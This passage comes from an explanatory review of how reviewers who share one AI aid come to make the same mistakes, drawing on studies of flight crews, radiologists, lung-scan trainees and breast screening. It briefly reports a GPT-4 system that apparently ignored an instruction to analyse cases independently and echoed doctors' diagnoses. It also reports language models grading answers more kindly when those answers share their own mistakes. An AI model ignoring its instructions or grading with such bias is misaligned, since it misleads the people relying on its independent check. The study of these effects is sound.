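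Most of the systems were also simulated. Researchers wrote the outputs shown to Dratsch's radiologists, the emissions checkers and the Greek teachers, and real errors may be more or less convincing than these. The mammography and aneurysm studies used real software, but the researchers picked cases on which it had failed, so the mix of errors does not match what a hospital would see.

The published results are averages for individual reviewers, so any figure for a pair, including the 64% and 30% for Dratsch's radiologists, depends on an assumption about how the errors overlap. Researchers could learn much about this overlap from the raw answers, without a new experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists who rate the same mammograms form 351 possible pairs, and researchers could count how often both members of each pair were wrong about the same mammogram.

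## Experiments in which several people used the same automated aid

Some researchers have tested people in pairs or groups, or counted how often separate users of one aid make errors on the same case. Their results differ widely. In early flight-simulator experiments, adding a second crew member made no measurable difference. In a recent trial with lung scans, readers who shared an AI made fewer errors in common than readers without AI.

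### Two people at one flight simulator

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes two experiments with students in a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map. A monitoring aid announced most events that needed a response and displayed an instruction. The researchers told the students that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid sometimes wasn't.

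In one experiment, 80 students worked alone, half of them with an automated aid. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups faced the same six events, so harder events can't explain the difference. The aid still helped overall, as students with it handled 88.7 of 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for the others. But if two students had used the aid separately, and their misses were otherwise independent, they would have missed about 17% of the unannounced events in common.

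Skitka and her team then compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. One member of each pair, the pilot, controlled the aircraft and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot was supposed to help watch for events while working through multiplication problems. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, for example to respond to a gauge that was reading normally.

Across both kinds of crew, pilots missed an average of 1.85 events and followed 3.25 wrong instructions, and having a second person made no significant difference to either. If students working alone erred at those rates, a co-pilot who watched just as carefully, erred independently and always spoke up would have cut the averages to about 0.6 and 1.8. Only the pilot responded, so the experiment can't show why this didn't happen. The co-pilot may have overlooked the same events, trusted the aid, been busy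 multiplying, or noticed a problem and failed to mention it.

The researchers also varied the training. They told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. They taught the rest about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. This last group followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students told they could verify and 3.31 for those told they must. None of the training reduced missed events, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference to either kind of error. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), the journal article on crews, also reports that training reduced errors of commission but not omission. One likely reason is that people have nothing to check when the aid doesn't alert them to an event.

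### Checking less because a colleague is checking

Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort when several people share a task. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested for it in a simulated chemical plant control room. An automated system made 144 diagnoses of the plant's condition. Participants could check each diagnosis by opening two readings, but they had only a few seconds to start checking and had to do two other tasks at the same time.

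The 36 participants, nearly all of them students, either worked alone or believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses. The researchers told partners that only the team's result would count and instructed them not to talk. Partners could not see each other's screens.

People working alone fully checked 112.3 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner fully checked 84.6 each. Pairs averaged 125.0 when counting every diagnosis that at least one partner fully checked, which was not significantly more than the average for people working alone.

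The second person added little because both partners checked less often than people working alone, not because they tended to skip the same diagnoses. If each partner had checked as often as a person working alone, and their lapses were independent, about 7 diagnoses would have gone unchecked by both. The actual number was 19, but at the rate partners actually checked, independent lapses would have left about 25.

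Social loafing requires people to know or believe that someone else is checking, whereas a shared input can mislead people who don't know of each other. Loafing could also occur if each person used a different aid. It raises each person's error rate, but it doesn't necessarily make the second person more likely to err on the cases the first one gets wrong.

The two links can also reinforce each other. In the earlier head-scan example, each radiologist misses 60% of the bleeds that the AI fails to outline, and both miss the same 1.84% of all bleeds. If each relied on the other to look carefully and missed 75% of those bleeds instead, both would miss the same 2.85% of all bleeds.

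The automation in Cymek and colleagues' experiment never failed, so they could count checks but not missed failures. Cymek's later paper, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. Participants with a partner who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as thoroughly as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

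An earlier experiment by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found the same pattern in the number of checks. Individual feedback can therefore restore effort, but neither reviewer learns from it which outputs are wrong.

Adding more people may make a team less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan (2004) in which social loafing makes each person about 15% less reliable as the team grows. In that calculation, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

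### Groups that discuss the AI's advice

Reviewers who discuss a case can correct each other, but they can also use the AI to settle an argument. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Participants saw each defendant's profile and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used. Ninety-three people worked alone. Another 233 formed 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

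COMPAS was right about only 56.7% of the defendants the researchers selected. Individuals were right 55.3% of the time and groups 57.8%, which was not a significant difference. But when COMPAS was wrong, individuals followed it 53% of the time and groups 68%. When it was right, individuals rejected it 37% of the time and groups 24%. Since there were only two possible answers, these figures are also the error rates *a* and *b*.

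One reason may be that some groups, according to the chat logs, went with COMPAS when they could not agree. Suppose that members judged independently at the rates for individuals, that three-person groups followed their majority, and that two-person groups adopted COMPAS's prediction whenever they disagreed. The groups would then have followed 65% of the wrong predictions and rejected 23% of the right ones, which is close to what Chiang and colleagues observed. But not every group worked this way, and some never mentioned COMPAS in their discussion.

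Adding a second reviewer can make the outcome worse if the AI breaks ties. Normally, either reviewer can stop an AI error by spotting it, but when disagreements go to the AI, both reviewers must spot it. With *a* at 53%, a pair would then accept 78% of the AI's errors, compared with 28% if either reviewer could stop the decision.

Chiang and colleagues also compared groups by how differently their members had weighed a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge in an earlier task. Groups with larger differences relied less on COMPAS but were no more accurate.

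### 576 novices reading lung scans

Members of the flight crews and chatroom groups could influence each other as well as use the same aid. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting errors, describes a simpler situation in which many individuals privately consult a single source.

In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested that situation in two trials at a large teaching hospital in China. The 576 participants were medical trainees with little experience reading scans. After a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, each trainee classified 30 chest CT scans as benign or malignant. Half of the scans showed cancer. Surgeons had removed the malignant nodules for laboratory examination, and the benign ones had not changed significantly in three years.

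A commercial AI system outlined the nodule in green, gave a probability of cancer and listed seven features, such as the nodule's volume and location. If a probability of at least 50% counts as a prediction of cancer, the AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans. The researchers warned trainees that the AI could be wrong and promised a cash award to the top 3%.

The first trial had 336 trainees in four groups of 84. One group had no AI, one had it only while reading the 30 scans, one had it only during the workshop, and one had it both times.

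He and colleagues measured shared mistakes in two ways. For their common-error index, they took each scan a trainee had misread and counted how many others in the same group had also misread it. They averaged these counts over the trainee's mistakes, then over the group. If a trainee misread two scans, and five others misread the first and six misread the second, that trainee would score 5.5. In the first trial, the highest possible score was 83.

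The other measure, the dependence penalty, is the accuracy a committee loses because its members' errors coincide. The researchers formed every possible committee of three within each group, more than 95,000 per group in the first trial, and took the majority answer for every scan:

Dependence penalty = accuracy expected from independent errors − actual accuracy

If three readers who are each right 67.8% of the time erred independently, their majority answer would be right 75.6% of the time. Committees without AI were right 70.5% of the time, 5.1 percentage points lower.

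The table also shows what the common-error index would be if errors were independent and all scans equally hard. That value is the error rate multiplied by the number of other readers in the group.

| AI assistance | One reader right | Common-error index | Index if independent | Committee right | Dependence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First trial** | | | | | |
| None | 67.8% | 47.1 | 26.7 | 70.5% | 0.051 |
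| While reading only | 75.5% | 25.7 | 20.3 | 82.6% | 0.023 |
| In training only | 71.0% | 41.3 | 24.1 | 73.3% | 0.064 |
| Both | 81.3% | 21.2 | 15.5 | 88.8% | 0.020 |
| **Second trial, last 15 scans** | | | | | |
| None | 77.8% | 31.9 | 17.5 | 82.1% | 0.052 |
| Only on the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 18.4 | 9.7 | 93.2% | 0.026 |
| Reduced, in training only | 82.4% | 29.4 | 13.9 | 86.1% | 0.058 |

Reading with the AI lowered the index from 47.1 to 25.7 and more than halved the penalty. Some of the drop in the index was inevitable, because readers who make fewer mistakes also share fewer. But higher accuracy explains only about 6 points of the 21-point drop.

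Dividing the index by 83 gives a rough conditional error probability. When one reader without AI misread a scan, another reader had about a 57% chance of misreading it too, compared with an overall error rate of 32%. With the AI, the chance was 31% and the overall error rate was 24.5%. On THERP's scale, the dependence between readers' errors was between moderate and high without the AI, and between low and moderate with it.

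### Why the shared AI made errors less alike

A shared AI links reviewers' errors to the extent that they err more often when it is wrong, and in this trial the difference was small. Trainees who had the AI only while reading erred on 33.3% of the five scans it got wrong and on 22.8% of the rest. The shared-input formula, q(1 − q)(a − b)², then gives the covariance that these two rates add:

1/6 × 5/6 × (0.333 − 0.228)² ≈ 0.0015

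The total covariance between two readers' errors, estimated from the common-error index, was roughly 0.079 without AI and 0.016 with it. Unaided trainees had many errors in common because some scans misled most of them. The AI prevented far more shared errors than its own mistakes caused.

The covariance of 0.0015 may not capture all of the AI's contribution, because it is calculated as if the five wrong outputs were equally misleading. One may have misled most readers and another hardly any. The trainees also saw a probability rather than a verdict, so which outputs count as wrong depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 95%, the AI was wrong on 13 scans. Trainees erred on 29.5% of those and 20.7% of the others, which still gives a covariance of only about 0.0019.

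The figures also do not show how much the AI contributed to the errors on the five scans, because He and colleagues report error rates on those scans only for trainees who read them with the AI. Unaided trainees might have found the same five scans harder or easier than average.

With the 50% cutoff, the AI's contribution was larger among trainees who had the AI both times. They erred on 34.5% of the scans the AI got wrong and 15.5% of the rest, which gives a covariance of about 0.005. Training had made them better at following correct outputs but no better at rejecting wrong ones. They still had the lowest index and the smallest penalty of the four groups. With the 95% cutoff, the gap between the two error rates disappears.

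Sharing an AI looks much riskier when reviewers seldom catch its mistakes. In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists erred 80.2% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong and 20.3% when it was right. With those error rates and an AI that was wrong on one case in six, the covariance between two radiologists' errors would be 0.050, more than 30 times the figure for the lung scans. For the very experienced radiologists it would be 0.019. COMPAS was wrong much more often, on 43.3% of the selected defendants. If two groups each discussed the same COMPAS prediction, and erred 68% of the time when it was wrong and 24% when it was right, the covariance between their errors would be about 0.048.

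But even 0.050 is below the 0.079 for the unaided lung-scan readers, so an AI with a large gap between *a* and *b* could still make readers' errors less dependent on each other overall if it removed enough of the difficulty that readers share.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed cancers

The overall accuracy of the lung-scan readers hides an increase in missed cancers. Unaided committees missed 17.5% of cancers, while committees whose members had the AI only while reading missed 21.6%. The share of benign scans wrongly called malignant fell from 41.5% to 13.2%.

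Individual trainees also missed more cancers with AI (29.4%, up from 21.2%), but their misses became less dependent. If errors had been independent and all scans equally hard, committees would have missed 11.6% of cancers without AI and 20.8% with it. Their actual miss rate was about six percentage points higher than this without AI and about one point higher with it. Looking only at this gap would have made the AI seem helpful, but the increase in individual misses outweighed the benefit of less dependence.

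Trainees who had the AI during both the workshop and the reading avoided this trade-off. Their committees missed 9.1% of cancers and raised false alarms on 13.2% of benign scans.

### After the help stops

Giving trainees AI assistance only during the workshop also improved individual accuracy, but it raised the dependence penalty from 0.051 to 0.064. Voting added only 2.3 percentage points to these trainees' accuracy, compared with the 8.7 it could have added if they had erred independently. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's annotations in training led everyone to approach scans similarly, whereas having the AI while reading let trainees compare it with their own judgement case by case. This is an interpretation, because they did not measure how the trainees reasoned.

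This group's penalty rose, but its common-error index fell from 47.1 to 41.3, and the gap between the actual index and the one expected under independence also fell. The penalty rose partly because voting can add more when individual readers are more accurate, so there was a larger potential gain to lose. The committees were still right more often than those without AI (73.3% compared with 70.5%). *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023), a paper on shared decision aids, describes such outcomes as a race between accuracy and diversity, in which a group gains if its members' average error falls faster than the diversity of their predictions.

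In the second trial, the researchers split 240 new trainees into three groups of 80. One had no AI, and another had the full AI for the first 15 scans and none for the last 15. The third had a reduced version during the workshop only. This version showed the nodule's location and the probability of cancer but not the list of features. They compared all three groups on the last 15 scans, which everyone read without AI.

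Trainees who had used the AI on the first 15 scans were right 87.7% of the time on the rest, compared with 77.8% for those who never had it. Their index was 18.4, compared with 31.9, and their penalty was half as large. More than half of the fall in the index came from their higher accuracy, so the evidence that their remaining errors became more varied is weaker than in the first trial. The reduced AI in the workshop again improved accuracy, to 82.4%, and left the penalty slightly higher than with no AI, at 0.058.

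That small difference of 0.006 is hard to interpret. He and colleagues report that all differences in the penalty were statistically significant, but they tested 5,000 simulated sets of committees drawn from the same trainees and scans. Running more simulations makes such a test more sensitive without adding readers or scans, so the test can't show whether the difference would recur with new trainees and scans.

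Using the AI on earlier scans benefited the trainees, whereas Vicente and Matute found that people kept making an AI's mistakes after it stopped helping them. Their AI was consistently wrong about certain images, so participants could learn its error as if it were a rule. The lung AI was usually right, and the trainees did not follow it blindly. On the first 15 scans, they rejected 75.6% of its wrong classifications and only 13.8% of its correct ones.

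## Tests of ways to keep reviewers' errors apart

When reviewers share an AI output, their joint errors tend to occur in the cases where the AI is wrong. An organisation that wants to keep the AI can have reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the output, combine human and AI judgements made separately, show the output to only one reviewer, or give each reviewer a different AI. Researchers have tested parts of these designs, but mostly on single reviewers, so the designs' effect on joint errors usually has to be inferred from other figures.

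### Judging before seeing the AI

A radiologist who writes down a finding before seeing the AI's outline has to read the scan without its help. If the outline then differs from the finding, the radiologist has a reason to look again, and the hospital has a record of the unaided opinion. This is meant to lower *a*, the error probability when the AI is wrong, but it could raise *b*, the error probability when the AI is right, because people who have committed to a wrong answer may stick to it even after seeing the AI's correct one.

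That trade-off can increase each reviewer's errors and still reduce the errors they share. Suppose judging first cut *a* from 60% to 40% in the head-scan example but doubled *b* from 2% to 4%. Each radiologist would miss 5.8% of bleeds instead of 4.9%, but the share that both miss would fall from 1.84% to 0.95%.

Those figures are invented, and the best recent trial of answering before consulting the AI did not measure *a* or *b*. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American doctors work through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. Forty-three answered each case before consulting the AI, and 27 could use it from the start. The doctors who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who began with the AI scored 85%, which was not significantly different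 from 82%. However, the group that began with the AI did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9%. Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, but the difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

The AI may have helped less when it answered second because the doctors stuck to their own answers, and also because it had less to add. The doctors in that group pasted their answers into the system with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases, half from each group, to see whether the AI's list contained all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases where the AI answered second and 3% of cases where it answered first.

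Here the doctor's answer influenced the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier preprint of the trial, reports that the researchers had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's input. They ran the comparison only because the person running the sessions noticed that the model seemed not to be following this instruction. For the cases where the AI answered first, they compared its answers with initial diagnoses from doctors in the other group, which it had never seen. The analysis is small and unplanned, but 14 of 29 cases against one of 29 is a large difference.

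The 48% counts repeated diagnoses, right or wrong, and involves one doctor at a time, so it doesn't measure joint human error. It does show how one doctor's mistake could reach another through the AI in a badly built version of this design, where the AI sees the first doctor's answer before producing the analysis that the second doctor reads. An instruction to the model is evidently not enough to prevent this. A safer system would run the AI on the case alone, store the result, and reveal it only after the doctor has answered.

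People can still abandon an answer after recording it. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), online participants in Japan made a prediction and stated their confidence before they saw any advice. When a single AI then contradicted a correct prediction, participants kept their answer 49% of the time when predicting incomes, 56% when predicting whether someone would want a second date, and 73% when predicting reoffending. Every participant answered first, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen the AI's prediction at the start.

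In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) recommend that clinicians always record their judgement before the AI's answer appears, and that an independent second clinician settle disagreements. They say that the proposal is conceptual and that they have not measured whether errors stay independent in a working clinic. The idea that pairs of reviewers would make fewer joint errors if they judged first is still an inference.

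### Combining separate judgements

An organisation can combine a human judgement and an AI judgement that did not influence each other by a fixed rule, instead of asking the person to weigh the AI's advice. One such rule is the hybrid confirmation tree, an alternative to a majority vote. If the first person and the AI disagree, a second person, also without AI advice, settles the disagreement.

With *u* as a person's error probability and *q* as the AI's, and all errors independent, the tree goes wrong in three ways:

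P(tree errs) = uq + (1 − u)qu + u(1 − q)u

The terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both wrong, where only the AI is wrong and the second person agrees with it, and where only the first person is wrong and the second person makes the same mistake. In a yes-or-no decision with *u* at 10% and *q* at 5%, the tree is wrong in 1.9% of cases and needs an average of 1.14 people per case. A three-person vote, in which the third person votes only if the first two disagree, is wrong in 2.8% of cases and needs an average of 2.18 people.

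The first term is the tree's weak point, because nobody else looks at a case when the first person and the AI make the same mistake. Suppose people still err on 10% of cases overall, but on 30% of the cases the AI gets wrong. The tree's error rate then rises to 3.3% and the three-person vote's to 3.2%, so the tree is no longer more accurate, even though the AI errs half as often as a person. The tree still needs far fewer people.

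Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing sets of human and machine answers, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, reoffending and geopolitical forecasts. For each case, they ran the tree with every ordered pair of people who had judged it, placing the machine's answer between theirs. The tree was more accurate than a three-person vote in all six sets, by 2.3 percentage points for reoffending and up to 10.4 for one of the skin cancer sets, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six. Much of its advantage over the vote must therefore come from replacing a person with a more accurate machine, whether or not keeping the judgements separate also helped.

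A second comparison deals with this problem by using the same AI on both sides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with individuals who saw the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves. The comparison used ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on tasks ranging from colonoscopy to fake hotel reviews. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall.

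The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right:

| | Tree compared with a person who sees the AI's advice | Tree compared with an unaided person |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (77% of cases) | 10.4 points more accurate | 15.9 points more accurate |
| AI wrong (23% of cases) | 11.9 points less accurate | 17.2 points less accurate |

An organisation that adopts the tree to catch more of the AI's mistakes would be disappointed. People who saw the AI's advice tended to stick with their initial view. When the AI correctly contradicted them, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it wrongly contradicted them, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The second person in the tree sided with a correct AI 71% of the time but rejected a wrong one only 47% of the time.

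The 47% is striking because these second people never saw the AI's answer, so they could not have deferred to it. They were also judging cases that the first person had got right, which should on average be easier for people, whereas the 71% comes from cases the first person had got wrong. The most likely explanation is that cases that mislead the AI also tend to mislead people. Separating the judgements removes the AI's influence but not this shared difficulty.

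The comparison also favours the tree, which uses a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the advised person always works alone. For an organisation that already pays for two reviewers, a comparison with two people who both see the AI would be more useful, but Berger and colleagues did not make one. The tree's advantage depended on the second person's unaided accuracy. People paired with someone from the top third did 5.6 to 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice, while those paired with someone from the bottom third did 1 to 3.3 points worse. The tree also did worse than an AI that explained its advice in three of 16 comparisons, all involving the hotel reviews, on which unaided people did little better than guess.

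In both studies, people worked alone and the researchers paired them afterwards. The accuracy figures therefore reflect the actual overlap between people's mistakes, but the published results do not show how often two people erred on the same case. The study of six datasets reports how strongly decisions were correlated. In five of the datasets, people's decisions correlated more closely with each other than with the machine's, and in the reoffending data the two correlations were nearly equal.

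If the tree were used in practice, the second person would know that a case had reached them because the first person and the AI disagreed. The people in these datasets had no such information. An organisation could hide the disagreement by also sending the second person some cases on which the first person and the AI agreed, but this would reduce the saving. The tree would also probably fail the two-person rule in the EU's AI Act, because only one person confirms a match when that person and the AI agree.

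### Showing the AI to one reviewer only

The simplest way to stop one AI output from misleading two reviewers is to hide it from one of them. In the head-scan example, this lowered the joint miss rate from 1.84% to 0.49% (0.049 × 0.10), assuming the aided and unaided radiologists' errors were independent.

To see how quickly shared hard cases erode that advantage, split the joint miss rate by whether the AI fails:

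P(both miss) = q × a × (unaided miss rate when the AI fails) + (1 − q) × b × (unaided miss rate when it succeeds)

The table keeps the unaided radiologist's overall miss rate at 10% and changes only how the misses are spread:

| Unaided miss rate where the AI fails | One aided, one unaided: both miss | Neither aided: both miss | Both aided: both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49% | 1.00% | 1.84% |
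| 30% | 1.07% | 1.21% | 1.84% |
| 50% | 1.65% | 1.84% | 1.84% |
| 60% | 1.94% | 2.32% | 1.84% |

The joint miss rate more than doubles by the second row. Above about 56%, hiding the AI from one radiologist is worse than showing it to both. At that point, an unaided radiologist catches barely more of the AI's failures than an aided one, and loses the AI's help on the other scans.

The evidence suggests that real cases lie somewhere in the middle. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2024 study of screening mammograms in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. The eye-tracking experiment with British breast-screening readers allows a rough estimate of the effect of aiding only one reader in a pair. If the two readers' errors are otherwise independent, both would miss about 18% of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, compared with the earlier estimates of 8%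 for two unaided readers and 37% for two aided ones. The aided reader would still benefit from the AI on the cancers it did flag.

None of the experiments described so far paired an aided reader with an unaided one, so all of these joint error rates are inferred. Researchers could test them directly with existing data. In the first Chinese lung-scan trial, 84 trainees read 30 scans without AI and another 84 read the same scans with it. Researchers could pair every aided trainee with every unaided one, for 7,056 pairs, and count how often both members misread the same scan.

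Keeping one reviewer unaided has drawbacks that the joint miss rate doesn't measure. In the original example, the mixed pair disagrees on 13.9% of bleeds, compared with 6.1% for two aided radiologists, so someone has to resolve more than twice as many disagreements. If the hospital resolves them by showing the unaided radiologist the AI's outline, or lets that radiologist read the aided colleague's report first, the AI's errors can still affect both radiologists. Taking turns in the unaided role may not fully remove the AI's influence either, since Vicente and Matute found that people can keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it.

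### Giving reviewers different AIs

An organisation could give the two reviewers different AI systems instead of withholding the AI from one of them. Both then get help, and a mistake by one system reaches only one person. But the benefit shrinks the more the systems' failures overlap. In the head-scan example, the radiologists' joint miss rate was 1% when each tool missed half of the bleeds that the other missed. If each misses four-fifths of them, the rate is 1.5%, not far below the 1.84% for a single shared tool.

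Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this overlap for language models. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time should both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they should agree on 82%. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, and each gets wrong 55% of the questions that the other gets wrong. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and on multiple-choice questions it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

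Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading models become more similar as the models become more capable. This weakens the case for simply buying the two best tools. But more capable models also make fewer mistakes, so the pair of reviewers can still do better with them. Suppose that better versions of both head-scan tools miss 2% of bleeds instead of 5%, but each repeats four-fifths of the other's misses instead of half. If *a* and *b* stay the same, the radiologists' joint miss rate still falls, from 1% to 0.62%. It would have fallen to 0.42% if the overlap had stayed at half.

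Similar models are also poor at checking each other. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for the models' actual accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a version of the questions with known answers. A reviewer who asks a second AI whether the first is right may therefore be falsely reassured.

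Buying AI systems from different companies only partly separates reviewers' errors. The systems' public training data overlaps, and Ghanem lists other things two systems can share, including an underlying model, the software around it and the method of checking. Ghanem expects a larger difference from tools that work on another principle, such as a program that applies fixed rules, but only for the kinds of error those tools cover. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written medical cases in which physicians' errors differed more from language models' errors than different language models' errors differed from each other. That favours keeping one reviewer unaided over buying a second language model, at least where unaided reviewers are reasonably accurate.

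Tsuchiya and Baba tested the effect of giving one person advice from several AIs. In the main part of their experiment, 260 people each made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70% of cases, with explanations written by a language model. People with three AIs did better than people with one when predicting incomes (73.7% correct against 70.6%) and second dates (a median of 68% against 64%), but not significantly better when predicting reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any of the tasks.

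Agreement among the AIs had a much larger effect than their number. The table gives results for people who saw three AIs and had initially disagreed with the majority of them:

| Task | Kept a correct answer when all three AIs were wrong | Kept a correct answer when two of the three were wrong | Switched to the right answer when all three AIs were right | Switched when two of the three were right |
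|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Second date | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more likely to keep a correct answer, but much less likely to accept a correction. When five AIs split three to two, people were no more accurate after the advice than before it.

Tsuchiya and Baba showed each person the whole panel and reported results for individuals, so they did not test giving different reviewers different AIs. If two reviewers see the same panel, they still share an output, and it is more persuasive than a single AI when the panel's members agree on a wrong answer. At the rate in the table, two people who would each have predicted an income correctly, and who decide independently, would both give up the right answer about 62% of the time when all three AIs were wrong. Showing each reviewer a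 different AI from the panel would prevent a false consensus from reaching either of them, and a dissenting AI would show up as a disagreement between the two reviewers. Whether they would then make fewer joint errors is still untested.

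## Observations of AI-assisted review in practice

Breast screening is a good place to look for shared errors outside the laboratory, because in many European programmes two radiologists already read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from Germany's programme for 2011 to 2016, when double reading without AI detected only about 70% of cancers. The rest include tumours that both readers overlooked and others that nobody could have seen at the time.

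### An AI as the first of two readers

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, simulated double reading with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader, either a commercial AI system or one of five radiologists, marked suspicious areas with boxes. Four other radiologists then each read all 220 cases as second readers, with the AI's boxes on about half and a radiologist's on the rest. They could keep, dismiss or add boxes, and their decision was final.

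The final decision was correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist read first. But when the researchers adjusted for whether the first reader was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first. They attribute this mainly to second readers being more willing to overturn the AI's false alarms.

Both results can hold because the AI made more mistakes to begin with. On its own it was right for 74.0% of breasts, compared with an average of 84.5% for the radiologists who read first. Second readers agreed with the AI on 80.3% of breasts and with another radiologist on 92.8%. Together, these figures give a rough account of what happened to the errors:

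| Per 1,000 breasts | AI reads first | Radiologist reads first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader wrong | 260 | 155 |
| Second reader corrects the error | 133 | 39 |
| Second reader overturns a correct reading | 65 | 34 |
| Final decision wrong | 192 | 150 |

Second readers corrected about half of the AI's errors but only a quarter of the radiologists'. The AI had left them more errors to correct. These figures are estimates, and the paper's counts of first and second readings imply slightly less agreement than its text reports.

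The AI's extra errors were false alarms, because the researchers had set it to find about as many cancers as the radiologists did. Second readers found some false alarms much more convincing than others, dismissing 63% of the AI's boxes around large harmless calcifications, 46% of those around small ones, and only 21% of those around harmless masses.

Missed cancers follow a different pattern. The second readers made 368 readings of breasts with cancer and missed the cancer in 45, including 32 where the first reader had also missed it. The second reader missed 62% of the cancers that the first had missed, but only 4% of those that the first had found. The 62% rate is slightly above high dependence on THERP's scale. The first reader's influence can't explain all of this overlap, since a faint tumour is hard for both readers to see.

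In the other 13 readings, the AI had marked the cancer and the radiologist dismissed the mark. No second reader dismissed a cancer that a radiologist had marked. If the cancers were split evenly between the two arrangements, second readers missed roughly 27 when they followed the AI and 17 when they followed a radiologist. Excluding the 13 dismissals, the AI and a radiologist both missed about 14 cancers, no more than the 17 that two radiologists missed. The AI-first arrangement seems to have found fewer cancers because radiologists rejected correct marks, not because they repeated the AI's omissions. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the many false alarms may have overloaded the radiologists. They also cite evidence from a Swedish trial that radiologists in consensus discussions give the AI's flags less weight than a colleague's.

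Telling second readers whether a person or the AI had read first raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. But the setting was far from routine. Readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and at the cancer rate of an ordinary programme they would have recalled 208 women per 1,000 for further tests when the AI read first, compared with about 37 in the German study described below.

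This arrangement also pairs one AI with one person, so its joint errors are not those of two people who share an AI output. Those errors could also be found in the raw data, because at least two of the second readers saw the same AI boxes for many of the cases.

### Sweden: two readers only when the AI is suspicious

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the AI-supported procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to read the images themselves before revealing the AI's marks.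 They were also instructed to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Under these rules, two readers saw the AI's output for the same exam only if the AI had given it a high score, so if the AI scored a cancer too low, it could mislead only one reader. When two readers did see the same output, they could still both miss a cancer because the AI marked the wrong spot, or both recall a healthy woman because of her high score.

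AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and needed 44% fewer readings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results, which cover interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without.

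That is good evidence that the process as a whole did not let many more cancers through, but it isn't a count of joint misses, and the abstract of the final results doesn't give one. In the standard group, an interval cancer had usually gone undetected by two people, although sometimes one of them may have flagged it and a consensus meeting cleared it. In the AI group, it could have gone undetected by one person and the software. Some interval cancers were not visible at screening.

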